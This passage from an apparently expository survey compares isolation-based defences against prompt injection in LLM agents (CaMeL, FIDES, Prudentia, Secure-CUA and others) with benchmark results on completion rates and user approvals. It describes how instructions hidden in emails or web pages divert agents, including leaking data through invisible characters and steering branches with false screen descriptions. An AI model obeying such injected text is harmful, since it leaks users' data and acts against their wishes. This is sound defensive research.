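An interpreter then runs the program. Untrusted text can determine whether the indented lines run, but it can't add a line. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent stays on paths set by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Kolluri and colleagues make the stronger claim that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on tool results, which is true of the program's text but not of which lines run.

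Control-flow integrity doesn't protect the arguments passed to tools, so CaMeL also tags each value with its origin and permitted readers. Before a tool runs, a policy written as a Python function checks these tags and can stop the agent from sending a confidential document to an address that came from an injected email. Foerster and colleagues point out that experts have to write these policies by hand, and that no method exists for deriving them automatically.

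FIDES keeps the same separation, but its planner chooses one call at a time and waits for each result before choosing the next. It also hides less, because a result goes into a variable only if its label would restrict the context. The program decides this field by field, so the planner may see an email's date but not its body. This partial view can mislead the planner. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants a password changed if there is a suspicious transaction. The planner could see the amounts and dates but not the subject lines. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without checking any subject line. Costa and colleagues regard this as a wrong decision that happened to complete the task.

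The planner in FIDES can also reveal a variable in full. This taints its context, and the label rules then apply to whatever it tries to do, so the timing matters. Kolluri and colleagues require their agent to call a planning tool first, justify revealing the variable, and list the calls it still intends to make. If it goes ahead without the user's endorsement, the program reveals all the other variables too, because hiding them no longer has any benefit.

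CaMeL's plan has to cover in advance everything that might happen during a task, including searches that find nothing and tools that fail. FIDES can react to such events as they occur, but it has to call the planner again at every step. *Kaer* (2026), a design for teams of agents, falls between the two. It starts with a minimal plan and revises it only when a subtask fails. The agent that failed might be under an attacker's control, so it can report the failure only by choosing from a list of conditions that the developers fixed beforehand. The revised plan must pass all the policies again, unless the user explicitly authorises an exception.

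Some tasks don't work with any of these designs. If a user asks an agent to complete whatever is due today in a to-do app, the planner can't know what to do without reading the list, which isolation keeps from it. Foerster and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation. A menu of actions helps where developers can guess the likely requests. Costa and colleagues suggest letting the quarantined model choose between scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding an email. For anything not on the menu, FIDES can show the planner the list and accept the taint, but it will then have to ask the user about most of the actions that follow. *The LLMbda Calculus* criticises CaMeL and FIDES as too rigid because they build the split between two models into their architecture.

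### Giving up arbitrary tasks

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude from these limits that a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as agents and their defences both depend on current language models, because better training and better filters only make attacks rarer. They ask instead which useful jobs an agent can do under constraints that rule the attack out. Willison calls this trade-off unpopular but realistic.

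The growing resistance of newer models weakens the case wherever an occasional leak is tolerable, but it leaves the point about guarantees standing.

The paper sets out six patterns, and each gives up something different:

| Pattern | How it works | A job it still allows | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Pointing a customer to their last order or the password settings | Following up on a result |
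| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads any data | Emailing today's schedule to the boss | Choosing a step in light of the last one |
| Map-reduce | A separate model judges each document, and the agent combines the restricted answers | Collecting invoices, ranking CVs | Reading documents side by side |
| Two models | The planner handles untrusted text only through variables | Booking a hotel that fits the user's criteria | Decisions that depend on free text |
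| Code, then execute | The planner writes a whole program in advance, as in CaMeL | Telling all regular collaborators about a holiday | Steps that nobody foresaw |
| Context minimisation | The program deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Summarising the relevant part of a medicine leaflet | Answers fitted to the user's wording |

Context minimisation deals with a different attacker from the others: a malicious user, or one who has pasted in a malicious prompt without noticing.

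Ten case studies show that the best pattern depends on the job. One concerns an assistant that sorts the files on a computer. If it commits in advance to two harmless-looking commands, one that finds files and one that moves them, an injection could still use them to put sensitive files on a public network drive. Fixing the choice of tools therefore leaves an outbound channel open. Map-reduce works better here. A separate model looks at each file and returns a yes, a no or a category, so at worst a malicious file is put in the wrong folder. The assistant can then gather tax documents or sort a downloads folder, but it can't do jobs that can't be split up file by file.

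An agent that answers questions from a company database can still write a query, and code to analyse and chart the results, without reading any of the data. But it can't look at the results and decide whether they answer the question, so it can't refine its query as a human analyst would.

For an email and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect little loss, because untrusted messages should rarely determine which actions it takes. Costa and colleagues' count supports this for AgentDojo's workspace setting, where only two of the 40 tasks are data-dependent, but the share is much higher in banking and Slack. Even a simple email task can leak data if the plan allows too much. When a user asks the assistant to reply with whatever information the sender wants, the sender's email shapes both the search and the answer. An instruction hidden in that email could widen the search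 to more sensitive material and have it added to the reply as invisible characters. The assistant would still be following the plan exactly, and the data would go to someone the user had agreed to write to.

The coding agent loses the most. In the safest design Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, it sees outside code and documentation only as the formal list of functions that Willison worried about. It gets none of the explanations or worked examples that most programmers look for first in a manual.

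## How many tasks do isolated agents fail on benchmarks?

Published results for isolated agents range from a drop of less than two percentage points in tasks completed to failure on every task in a benchmark. Most of this variation comes from how much the planner is allowed to see and how many tasks depend on text an outsider could have written. Better models reduce some of these losses but barely change others.

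### The FIDES experiment

In 2025, Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the early reasoning model o1. Both models are long out of date, so the scores are a historical baseline, but the experiment is still worth studying because it tested hiding data and blocking actions separately.

AgentDojo has no security labels, so Costa and colleagues added them. They marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks puts text there. Some attacks put text in email bodies, so they marked every email body as untrusted, regardless of who sent it.

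They then gave each of 27 tools a policy. Most, such as those for deleting an email or sending money, ran only if the call satisfied the trusted-action rule. Sending a message, creating a calendar event or adding text to a file had to satisfy either that rule or the permitted-flow rule, and adding people to a calendar event had to satisfy both. The permitted-flow rule also blocked any message containing an untrusted link.

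These policies were looser than the general rules in one respect. The trusted-action check covered the decision to call a tool but not the labels of the tool's arguments. A payment to an account number taken from an untrusted file could therefore go through, as long as the planner had not read the file. Also requiring a trusted recipient would have blocked more tasks.

When the program stopped a call, it notified the agent, which could then try something else. The table shows the percentage of tasks GPT-4o completed without an attack, averaged over five runs.

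| Version of the agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Labels and blocking, nothing hidden | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| Untrusted data hidden, nothing blocked | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| Hiding and blocking (full FIDES) | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

The simple average gives each setting the same weight, although workspace has more than twice as many tasks as banking. If every task is weighted equally, the average is about 82% for the undefended agent and about 52% for full FIDES.

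When Costa and colleagues added AgentDojo's attacks, 152 injections succeeded against the undefended agent, and none succeeded against any version with blocking. The attacks also distracted the undefended agent from its tasks, lowering its average completion rate to 72%. Full FIDES stayed at 50%, so the gap between them narrowed from 34 points to 22.

### Where the 34 points went

Hiding untrusted data, with no blocking at all, cost about 24 of the 34 points. Blocking cost the other 11 or so.

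In the version that only hid data, no rule blocked the agent, and the planner could reveal any variable it needed. But GPT-4o was bad at working this way. It confused variable names and often failed to query the quarantined model, even though it had done so correctly on other tasks.

Most of the failures caused by blocking were intended. In banking tasks, for example, the agent often read a file of instructions, and the program then refused to schedule the payment or change the customer's details. A few failures resulted from the model's mistakes. In one Slack task, GPT-4o tainted its context by fetching a list of channels, even though the user had already named the right one.

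How much of the loss each restriction accounts for depends on which one is counted first. Blocking alone lowers the undefended agent's success rate from 84.3% to 41.9%, and adding hiding raises it to 50.0%. So hiding data hurts the agent only when nothing else restricts it. Once the program blocks actions from a tainted context, hiding data lets the agent take actions that would otherwise be blocked. The travel setting is an exception, because the policies allow many of the tools the agent needs there even in a tainted context. Blocking alone did no damage in that setting, and hiding data made the agent perform much worse.

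The stronger model changed the balance:

| Simple average of the four settings | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| Untrusted data hidden, nothing blocked | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| Hiding and blocking | 50.0% | 60.8% |

The two models did equally well without a defence, but o1 was far better at working with data it could not see. Costa and colleagues report that hiding data lowered o1's score by 6.3 points, though in the workspace setting o1 did better with the data hidden.

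The loss from blocking rose from about 11 points to about 17, probably because a competent agent reaches the forbidden step and is refused, while a confused one fails earlier. The overall loss still fell from 34 points to 23, and most of the remaining loss was due to the policy.

### What a better model cannot recover

In a data-dependent task, the planner has to learn something from the data before it acts. If the data is untrusted, the tested policies generally block the action, so even a perfect model would be blocked just as GPT-4o was.

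That limits the success rate in each setting to roughly the share of tasks that are not data-dependent. The last column gives the results for o1 with hiding and blocking.

| Setting | Data-dependent tasks | Rough ceiling | Completed by o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 5.0% | 95.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 90.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 57.1% | 54.3% |

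In banking and Slack, o1 was already at or near the ceiling. A better model could still gain a lot in the other two settings. Isolation explains only part of the shortfall there, because even with no defence o1 completed just 70% of workspace tasks and 82% of travel tasks.

The ceiling is only approximate. An agent can pass some data-dependent tasks by doing nothing. In one banking task, for instance, the agent is told to pay a bill "like last month" but has no way to find the details, and the correct response is to leave it unpaid. FIDES's restricted yes-or-no answers might also recover a few more tasks, but Costa and colleagues left that feature out of this experiment because most AgentDojo tasks don't need it.

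Agents completed some of the tasks by luck. Costa and colleagues also tested a stricter agent that could pass variables along but could not read them or ask about them. Averaged across settings, only about 21% of tasks can be done that way, yet GPT-4o completed 46.5%. It recommended the right hotel without having seen any ratings. When asked for the price of a New Year's gift, it picked the only transaction dated 1 January. With o1, the same agent completed 18%, perhaps because o1 more often obeyed the instruction to stop when it needed to see the data. GPT-4o's scores with hidden data are therefore probably slightly inflated.

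### Tasks that need a new plan halfway through

Every task in the benchmark *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) forces the agent to change course, while few tasks in AgentDojo do. Its 60 tasks cover shopping, software projects on GitHub and daily life. They take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's, and typically involve three applications. Each task also includes at least one helpful third-party instruction that the agent has to follow, much as a shopper has to log in when a checkout page requires it.

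The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 51.7 | 60.0 |
| Tools chosen before reading any data | 8.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| CaMeL | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Progent | 6.7 | 25.0 | 13.3 |
| DRIFT | 30.0 | 36.7 | 33.3 |

CaMeL, which writes its whole program before the agent reads anything, completed no tasks with any model. Choosing the tools in advance did almost as badly, because the agent excluded tools that looked irrelevant to the request but later proved essential.

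The other two systems can adapt during the task. Progent revises the agent's tool permissions as it works, but with so many tools to choose from, its mistakes accumulated until the agent had almost no useful tools left. Like CaMeL, DRIFT starts with a plan, but a validator can approve later changes to it. DRIFT kept more than half of the undefended agent's completion rate, and attacks succeeded in 0.8% to 3.1% of cases. That is a much better trade-off between task completion and security than CaMeL's on these tasks, but it depends on the validator's judgement while the agent is running. CaMeL's control over the agent's actions doesn't depend on a judgement of that kind.

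Li and colleagues chose older models for this comparison because newer ones have probably seen the standard attacks in training. That choice matters little for CaMeL's score of zero, which results from its fixed program. *AgentDyn* contains only the kind of task that such a program handles worst, so the score applies to those tasks and doesn't indicate how common they are. In AgentDojo, Li and colleagues count 6 of the 97 tasks as needing a new plan along the way, while Costa and colleagues call 20 data-dependent. The smaller count seems to leave out tasks with a branch that can be planned in advance, such as booking a hotel only if its rating is above four.

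Other branches are impossible to predict in useful detail. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to run a set of tests and fix the ones that fail. The agent can plan in advance to run the tests, read the error log and change the code, but it can't know what to change until it reads the log. If a call fails in a way the plan doesn't cover, an agent held strictly to that plan may repeat the same call and never finish.

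### Agents that operate a screen

An agent that works by looking at a screen and clicking seems an even worse candidate for upfront planning. To send an email, it has to find the right button instead of calling a "send email" tool. The button's position depends on which window is open, and a cookie notice may be covering it. Such agents normally look at the screen again before every action.

Foerster and colleagues nevertheless adapted CaMeL to this kind of work in 2026. They tested their system, CaMeL-NOVA, on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs such as a web browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. The planner writes the complete program without ever seeing the screen. Each part of the program follows the same routine:

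1. A quarantined vision model describes what is on the screen.
2. A second quarantined call compares the description with a guess that the planner wrote in advance, such as "a cookie notice is visible", and reports whether it holds.
3. The interpreter follows the branch written for that result and clicks or types.

This makes the programs very long, because the planner has to prepare for screens that may never appear. The figures below are averages per plan.

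| | AgentDojo | OSWorld, without the routine | OSWorld, CaMeL-NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |

Roughly half of the steps in a CaMeL-NOVA plan are fallbacks that go unused in any given attempt, but they are still worth writing. On one set of 60 tasks, with three attempts at each, the agent completed 35 with CaMeL-NOVA's planning routine and 11 without it. Plans made without the routine were simpler and had few fallbacks, so one early mistake usually made the later steps fail.

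Much of the improvement came from advice that Foerster and colleagues wrote into the planner's instructions. They explained how to dismiss cookie notices, what to do when a click has no effect, and why the agent should explore a website before leaving it. One OSWorld task starts on drugs.com and asks the agent to browse "the natural products database". Without strong advice to stay on the open site, the planner tended to search the web for other databases it had learned about in training. The right page was several menus down, under drug categories, and the planner had to guess that route because it couldn't see the menus.

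### One attempt or five

Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL-NOVA retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on a set of 109 tasks when the agent gets five attempts at each.

The 109 tasks are those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved in a single run without isolation. The undefended score on this set is 100% by construction, although Claude might well fail some of the tasks in a second run. Foerster and colleagues made similar sets for two smaller open models. The table shows how many of each model's solved tasks CaMeL-NOVA also completed when that model read the screen.

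| Model that defines the set | Tasks | One attempt | Three attempts | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 28.4% | 52.3% | 56.9% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 28.9% | 48.7% | 63.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 41.7% | 58.3% | 65.0% |

The isolated agent completed 31 of Claude's 109 tasks with one attempt and 62 with five. The second figure includes every task where at least one of the five attempts succeeded, which assumes that someone can recognise the successful one. Foerster and colleagues describe this figure as an upper bound. They also note that the plans don't depend on one another, so a system could write several at once and choose among them or merge them.

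Choosing between plans before running any of them would be valuable, but nobody has yet shown how well it works here. Running all five is practical only when a failed attempt does no harm. The benchmark can restore the computer to its original state before each attempt, but a user can't take back a wrong email that an agent has sent, so 28% is the more relevant figure for everyday use.

The tasks in Claude's set are also fairly short. Foerster and colleagues stopped the undefended agents after 15 steps to save time and money. With that limit, Claude scored 37.7% on the whole benchmark, compared with a published score of 58.1% with 50 steps. The set therefore leaves out tasks that Claude can solve only with more than 15 steps, which are probably even harder to plan without seeing the screen.

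Results varied widely between programs. Within five attempts, the isolated agent completed 11 of Claude's 12 tasks in a code editor and 7 of its 8 in an email program, but only 4 of 13 in the spreadsheet and none of 4 in a video player.

The other headline result, an improvement of up to 19% for a small open model, compares three attempts by the isolated agent with one attempt by UI-TARS on its own. Both scores include 30 tasks that OSWorld can't check automatically and counts as successes by default. Without those 30 tasks, and with one attempt each, UI-TARS completed 60 of 339 tasks alone and 51 with isolation. The isolated agent also had help from a separate, much larger planner, which gave it a second advantage in the 19% comparison, besides the extra attempts.

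The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of model reading the screen. On the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had solved, the three screen-reading models scored within 3.3 points of one another after five attempts. When Foerster and colleagues compared nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 completed 12 and the two weakest completed 4 each. Weaker planners left out fallbacks or had no good strategy for navigating a complex program. Some also wrote almost the same plan every time, so extra attempts helped little. This suggests that newer models should get better at planning without seeing the screen, much as o1 did better with hidden data.

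Letting the planner choose one step at a time, as FIDES does, made little difference as long as the screen stayed hidden. The planner could receive the result of a yes-or-no check but never the screen's contents. This version completed 33.3% of the 60 tasks with one attempt and 66.7% with five, compared with 41.7% and 65.0% for the upfront plans.

CaMeL-NOVA also leaves out CaMeL's policies on where data may go, because a click at a given point on the screen has no fixed meaning for a policy to check. Blocked transfers therefore don't affect these figures, and adding such checks could only lower them. Branch steering through false observations of the screen also remains possible.

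### Showing the planner the trusted part of the screen

Much of what appears on a screen is not under an attacker's control. On a shopping site, customers write the reviews, but the site's developer provides the buttons and field names. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to let the planner see part of the page.

Their program puts numbered placeholders over everything an outsider could have written. The planner sees what is left and writes a very short program for only the next action. Suppose the user wants to copy a customer's review into a product's description field. The planner sees the field and a placeholder where the review is, and writes an instruction to fetch the text behind the placeholder and type it into the field. A separate model locates the field on the covered page, and ordinary code inserts the text. The planner then gets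 the new screen, again with placeholders, and writes the next program.

A program may query an isolated model about the covered text. If the reply is a number, a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list, the program can use it to choose between actions the planner has already written. If the reply is free text, the program can only put it into a field or the final answer, or check whether it matches a phrase fixed in advance. The planner receives none of these replies.

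Choudhary and colleagues tested the system on 400 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of working copies of websites. They used a forum, a shop, the shop's administration pages and a site for managing code. They ran each task five times, without any attacks, with each of three 2026 models: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Undefended | 55.12% |
| Secure-CUA, one action at a time on a partly covered screen | 53.55% |
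| CaMeL adapted to screens, whole plan in advance | 13.17% |

The upfront plans kept about 24% of the undefended agent's performance, close to the 28% for single attempts on OSWorld. Secure-CUA kept about 97%. Seeing the buttons and responding to each new page seems to make up for almost all the performance lost by covering the text.

That contrast probably exaggerates the weakness of upfront planning, because the CaMeL version used the older GPT-5 as its planner in every test, whatever model the other two agents used, and the OSWorld results show how much the planner matters. But even with a better planner, the CaMeL version would have to quadruple its score to catch up.

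The average loss of 1.57 points also combines large gains and losses. Gemini did better with Secure-CUA on all four sites, by 20.4 points on the shop's administration pages, while Claude Opus 5 lost as much as 13.4 points on one site. Choudhary and colleagues suggest that dividing the work among several models makes crowded pages easier for the planner. If so, part of the gain is unrelated to security and offsets a real loss elsewhere in the average.

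The agents needed the covered text. They made 11 queries per task on average, and almost half of those returned free text. Agents that could get back only numbers and fixed choices would have struggled with many of these tasks.

The result is best compared with the FIDES version that hid data but blocked nothing. In both cases, the loss reflects how well a model works around text it can't see. It fell from 24 points with GPT-4o to 6.3 with o1, and is less than two here, though on a different benchmark. Secure-CUA has no loss like the 17 points that o1 lost to blocking. It lets a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text decide between two actions, which the policies in the FIDES experiment did not, and it keeps no list of who may read each piece of data.

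It also depends on someone sorting each page into trusted and untrusted parts. Choudhary and colleagues wrote 231 entries by hand to do this for the four sites, and they assumed that each site's developer was honest. If a site might belong to the attacker, the program would have to cover the buttons too, and the planner would again have to work without seeing the page.

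## Does the usual comparison overstate the loss?

Most published estimates of the loss compare agents working under different conditions. For an isolated agent, the program blocks any action that breaks a rule, and the task often fails. The undefended agent carries out every action immediately, as if a user had checked and approved each one without any effort. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this makes isolation look worse than it is, because many real agents pause for user approval. For example, GitHub's Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code can read on its own but needs the user's approval for its other tool calls.

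If the alternative to isolation is asking the user about every consequential action, labels reduce the user's work, because the program has to ask only about actions that break a rule. Completion rates don't measure this reduction.

### Counting approvals

Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures, which they call "HITL load" (for "human in the loop") and "TCR@k". Suppose an agent attempts n tasks. For task i, let cᵢ be 1 if the agent completes it and 0 if not, and let aᵢ be the number of actions that need a person's approval. For an undefended agent, aᵢ counts every consequential action. For an agent with labels, it counts only actions that break a rule. The total number of approvals is

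A = Σ cᵢ × aᵢ, summed over all n tasks,

and the completion rate with at most k approvals per task is

C(k) = (number of tasks with cᵢ = 1 and aᵢ ≤ k) ÷ n.

C(0) is the share of tasks the agent completes on its own, and C(∞) is the share it completes if the user approves everything. The usual comparison subtracts C(0) for the isolated agent from C(∞) for the undefended agent.

Suppose Ana gives the same three tasks to an undefended agent and an isolated one. Both can complete all three if she approves everything they ask for.

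| Task | Approvals, undefended agent | Approvals, isolated agent |
|---|---|---|
| Count Friday's appointments | 0 | 0 |
| Forward the latest email to Ben | 1 | 0 |
| Do the two jobs listed in a supplier's email | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 2 |

The isolated agent can forward the email without asking for approval because its planner never reads the email. Without any approvals, the isolated agent completes two tasks and the undefended agent completes one. With up to two approvals per task, both complete all three. The usual comparison allows approvals only for the undefended agent, so it finds that isolation loses 33 percentage points (two tasks against three). If neither agent may ask for approval, isolation gains 33 points instead.

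The total A leaves out failed tasks. Kolluri and colleagues reason that a user would notice the agent making no progress and stop it, and in most of their failed runs the agent kept trying forbidden actions. But the user would have to deal with some of those requests before stopping the agent, so A understates the interruptions. A also falls when an agent fails more often. If the isolated agent failed the supplier's two jobs, its total would drop from 2 to 0.

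### The Prudentia experiment

Kolluri and colleagues then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner also receives the security rules. They compared four agents on AgentDojo, running each five times with every model. They assumed the user would grant every request on a completed task. The basic agent has no labels and needs approval for all consequential actions. Another agent adds labels but hides nothing, and the other two are FIDES and Prudentia. The policies come from the original FIDES experiment.

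| Model | Agent | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Basic | 24.3% | 62.5% | 48.2 |
| | Labels only | 35.5% | 62.5% | 32.4 |
| | FIDES | 50.1% | 64.3% | 18.8 |
| | Prudentia | 59.1% | 69.8% | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | Basic | 32.8% | 70.1% | 48.6 |
| | Labels only | 42.5% | 70.1% | 34.6 |
| | FIDES | 53.2% | 75.7% | 36.8 |
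| | Prudentia | 59.4% | 73.2% | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| | Labels only | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| | FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| | Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

With o3-mini, the usual comparison puts FIDES 12.4 points behind the undefended agent. With no approvals for either, FIDES is 25.8 points ahead.

Prudentia's lead over the basic agent depends heavily on the user accepting no interruptions. The basic agent's 48.2 approvals are spread over about 61 completed tasks, so most tasks need one or none. If the user will approve one action per task, the basic agent completes 54.4% with o3-mini and Prudentia completes 66.1%, which cuts the lead from 34.8 points to 11.7.

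With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, FIDES completed 2.5 percentage points more tasks than Prudentia but needed 17.6 more approvals, almost twice as many. Only the difference in approvals is larger than the variation between runs. FIDES also needed slightly more approvals than labels alone, at least partly because it completed more tasks. Kolluri and colleagues say that labels and FIDES reduce approvals by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 compared with the basic agent. Their full results support this for o3-mini, but for o4-mini the factor is only 1.3 to 1.4.

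The best result was with GPT-5. Prudentia completed 72.7% of the tasks without approvals, about as many as the basic agent completed with unlimited approvals, so even the usual comparison shows no loss. Some of this probably has nothing to do with isolation. The instructions for FIDES include general advice that the basic agent doesn't get, such as always following the user's formatting requests, and Prudentia adds a planning step. Prudentia itself completed 80.0% with approvals, so it loses 7.3 points, or about seven tasks, without them. It has little left to gain without approvals, since only about 79% of AgentDojo's tasks are data-independent.

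The older GPT-4o did worse with Prudentia than with FIDES. It completed 42.5% of tasks without approval with Prudentia, compared with 50.3% with FIDES, and needed 23.8 approvals rather than 7.8. Kolluri and colleagues observe that reasoning models handle the added complexity of labels and hidden data better.

Prudentia also costs much more to run. With GPT-4o, the only model with full cost estimates, an average banking task cost 0.4 cents with labels alone, 1.5 cents with FIDES and 3.9 cents with Prudentia. For workspace tasks, the costs were 1.0, 1.7 and 3.9 cents. With o4-mini, Prudentia took about two to three times as many turns as the agent with labels alone, so the user waits longer. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce these costs.

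### Why it helps to tell the planner the rules

FIDES enforces its rules without explaining them to the planner, so the planner may reveal an email it didn't need to read, and the program then refuses the planner's next message. In Prudentia, the description of each tool states whether calls to it are always allowed, change something or send data. The planner also keeps track of the label on its context, so it can work out which calls will need approval and avoid some of them. Ana's agent, for example, could send the reminder to Ben before opening the venue's email.

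On data-independent tasks, Prudentia's completion rate without approvals was up to 25% higher than FIDES's. The program still checks every call the same way, so a planner that misunderstands the rules may bother the user unnecessarily but can't bypass the check.

Prudentia's planner can also request an endorsement, which saves the most approvals when one text leads to many actions. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a harmless email with a ten-item to-do list, where each item requires a consequential action. With an endorsement, the agent can complete all ten items after one approval request instead of ten. On data-dependent tasks, this option cut approvals by up to a factor of 2.5 compared with FIDES.

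Counting an endorsement as one approval understates the effort it takes. To approve a payment, a user checks the payee and the amount. To endorse the email, the user has to search all of it for a hidden instruction before seeing any of the actions it will lead to. The user is interrupted a tenth as often, but the attention required falls by less, and a mistake does more damage.

Sometimes the agent doesn't need an endorsement. In one AgentDojo run, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. Prudentia read the calendar entries and the email without asking, because it only had to write an answer. The run counts as needing no approvals, yet the link came from an email body that an outsider could have written. The user was presumably about to click it. The approval count doesn't reflect this risk because the rules govern only the agent's own actions.

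### Why the WASP tasks suit isolation

Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser. It has 84 test cases on copies of the forum Reddit and of GitLab, where programmers manage code. In each case, the user wants the agent either to post a comment or to upvote a post, and a forum post or GitLab issue contains an attack.

The agent reads each page as an accessibility tree, a text outline that browsers also provide to screen readers. Kolluri and colleagues marked all user-written content as untrusted and hid it in variables, but left buttons and input fields visible. The trusted-action rule applied to clicking, typing and moving between pages, but not to scrolling or hovering.

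| Result across four OpenAI models | Basic agent | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, GitLab | 14.6–29.2% | 0% |
| Attack success rate, Reddit | 36.1–61.1% | 0% |
| Average approvals per task | 1.00–3.65 | 0 |
| Completed with unlimited approvals, GitLab | 62.5–72.9% | 72.9–85.4% |
| Completed with unlimited approvals, Reddit | 25.0–47.2% | 50.0–63.9% |

The attack figures include every case in which an injection diverted the agent, even if the attacker did not achieve their goal. With every model, Prudentia completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent and took about as many turns. The injected text often confused the basic agent, but Prudentia's planner never read it.

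These tasks are ideal for isolation because an agent can upvote a post or leave a comment without reading anything an outsider wrote. Every task is therefore data-independent, and no action has to break a rule. The saving in approvals is also somewhat artificial, because a user who has to approve three or four clicks and keystrokes to post one comment might as well post it by hand.

A later study shows how much the measured loss depends on the choice of tasks. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) built an agent that covers the whole screen by default and uncovers only what the operator of a site or program controls. It never asks for approval during a task, but it can check some untrusted values against trusted sources. They tested it on 42 tasks adapted from WASP and on two sets of ordinary tasks without attacks. The table shows the share of tasks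 the agent completed with each of two planner models.

| Tasks | Qwen3.8-27B, undefended | Qwen3.8-27B, isolated | GPT-5.6-Luna, undefended | GPT-5.6-Luna, isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WASP, with attacks | 81.7% | 88.9% | 97.6% | 100% |
| 36 desktop tasks from OSWorld | 58.3% | 30.6% | 58.3% | 38.9% |
| 99 tasks on ten websites | 90.9% | 50.5% | 91.9% | 49.5% |

On the WASP tasks, isolation again caused no loss. On the ordinary website tasks, the agent lost more than 40 points, because many of them require it to act on outsiders' text that it can't independently check. For instance, if a user wants a laptop in a certain condition, the only description of its condition may be the seller's. Approvals could let the agent complete some of these tasks, but each would interrupt the user, so the WASP result of no approvals and no loss doesn't apply to them.

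The security benefit on WASP has also shrunk. Attacks on Seip and colleagues' undefended agent succeeded in only 4.8% of cases with one model and 7.1% with the other. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that all 40 attempts to reproduce the main techniques from WASP and three other attack studies failed on frontier models.

### Would anyone have approved every action?

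Kolluri and colleagues assume that without isolation, a person would review every consequential action, but many people don't work that way. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of agent loops, the instructions that let agents run repeatedly without a prompt for each step. Only 36% of the loops included human approval, mostly for actions that were destructive, financial, external or on live systems. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common arrangements: a person approves each consequential action beforehand, a person reviews the results afterwards, or the agent stops only when it detects a particular risk.

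For a user who lets an agent run unattended, the usual comparison measures the lost work correctly. With o3-mini, that user would get 62.5% of the tasks done without isolation and 59.1% with Prudentia, with no approval requests either way. In return, isolation adds protection from attacks. For a user who already approves every action, the fair comparison is between 48.2 approvals and 16.4. Most people probably fall in between, approving payments but not calendar entries, and neither measure describes them well.

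The argument also depends on users reviewing approval requests carefully. Kolluri and colleagues treat the basic agent as equally secure because they assume the user would stop any action caused by an injection. They also warn that frequent requests can lead people to approve without looking. If that happens, the basic agent's 48.2 approvals take less attention than the count suggests and provide less protection. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly argues that an agent whose approvals are a formality is in practice more autonomous than its settings indicate. How carefully people review requests is a separate empirical question.

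Even careful label checks can replace approvals only as a defence against attacks. A payment can satisfy every rule and still go to the wrong person because the model misread the request. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that labels don't catch such mistakes. A bank that must have a person sign off on each transfer would therefore still need all of those approvals.

### What happens if the labels are wrong

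All the approval counts depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues assume in their model that data is labeled, and Kolluri and colleagues promise security only when the labels are appropriate. If a developer wrongly marks an outsider's text as trusted, the program will allow the resulting actions without requiring approval. The approval count then falls and the completion rate rises, so the error looks like an improvement on both measures.

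Seip and colleagues measured how often such errors occur when a language model writes the labels. They hand-labelled 160 screens from 18 web domains and 13 desktop programs to check two methods. An earlier method, which works only on web pages, shows everything unless a model's rules hide it. With the two models they tried, it left 44.1% and 36.7% of the untrusted free text visible. Their own method starts with everything hidden, and it left none of that text visible. But on the web pages it also hid 76.9% and 56.3% of the trusted items, compared with about 5% for the earlier method. An agent that can't see most of the buttons and menus will fail tasks for reasons unrelated to the security rules.

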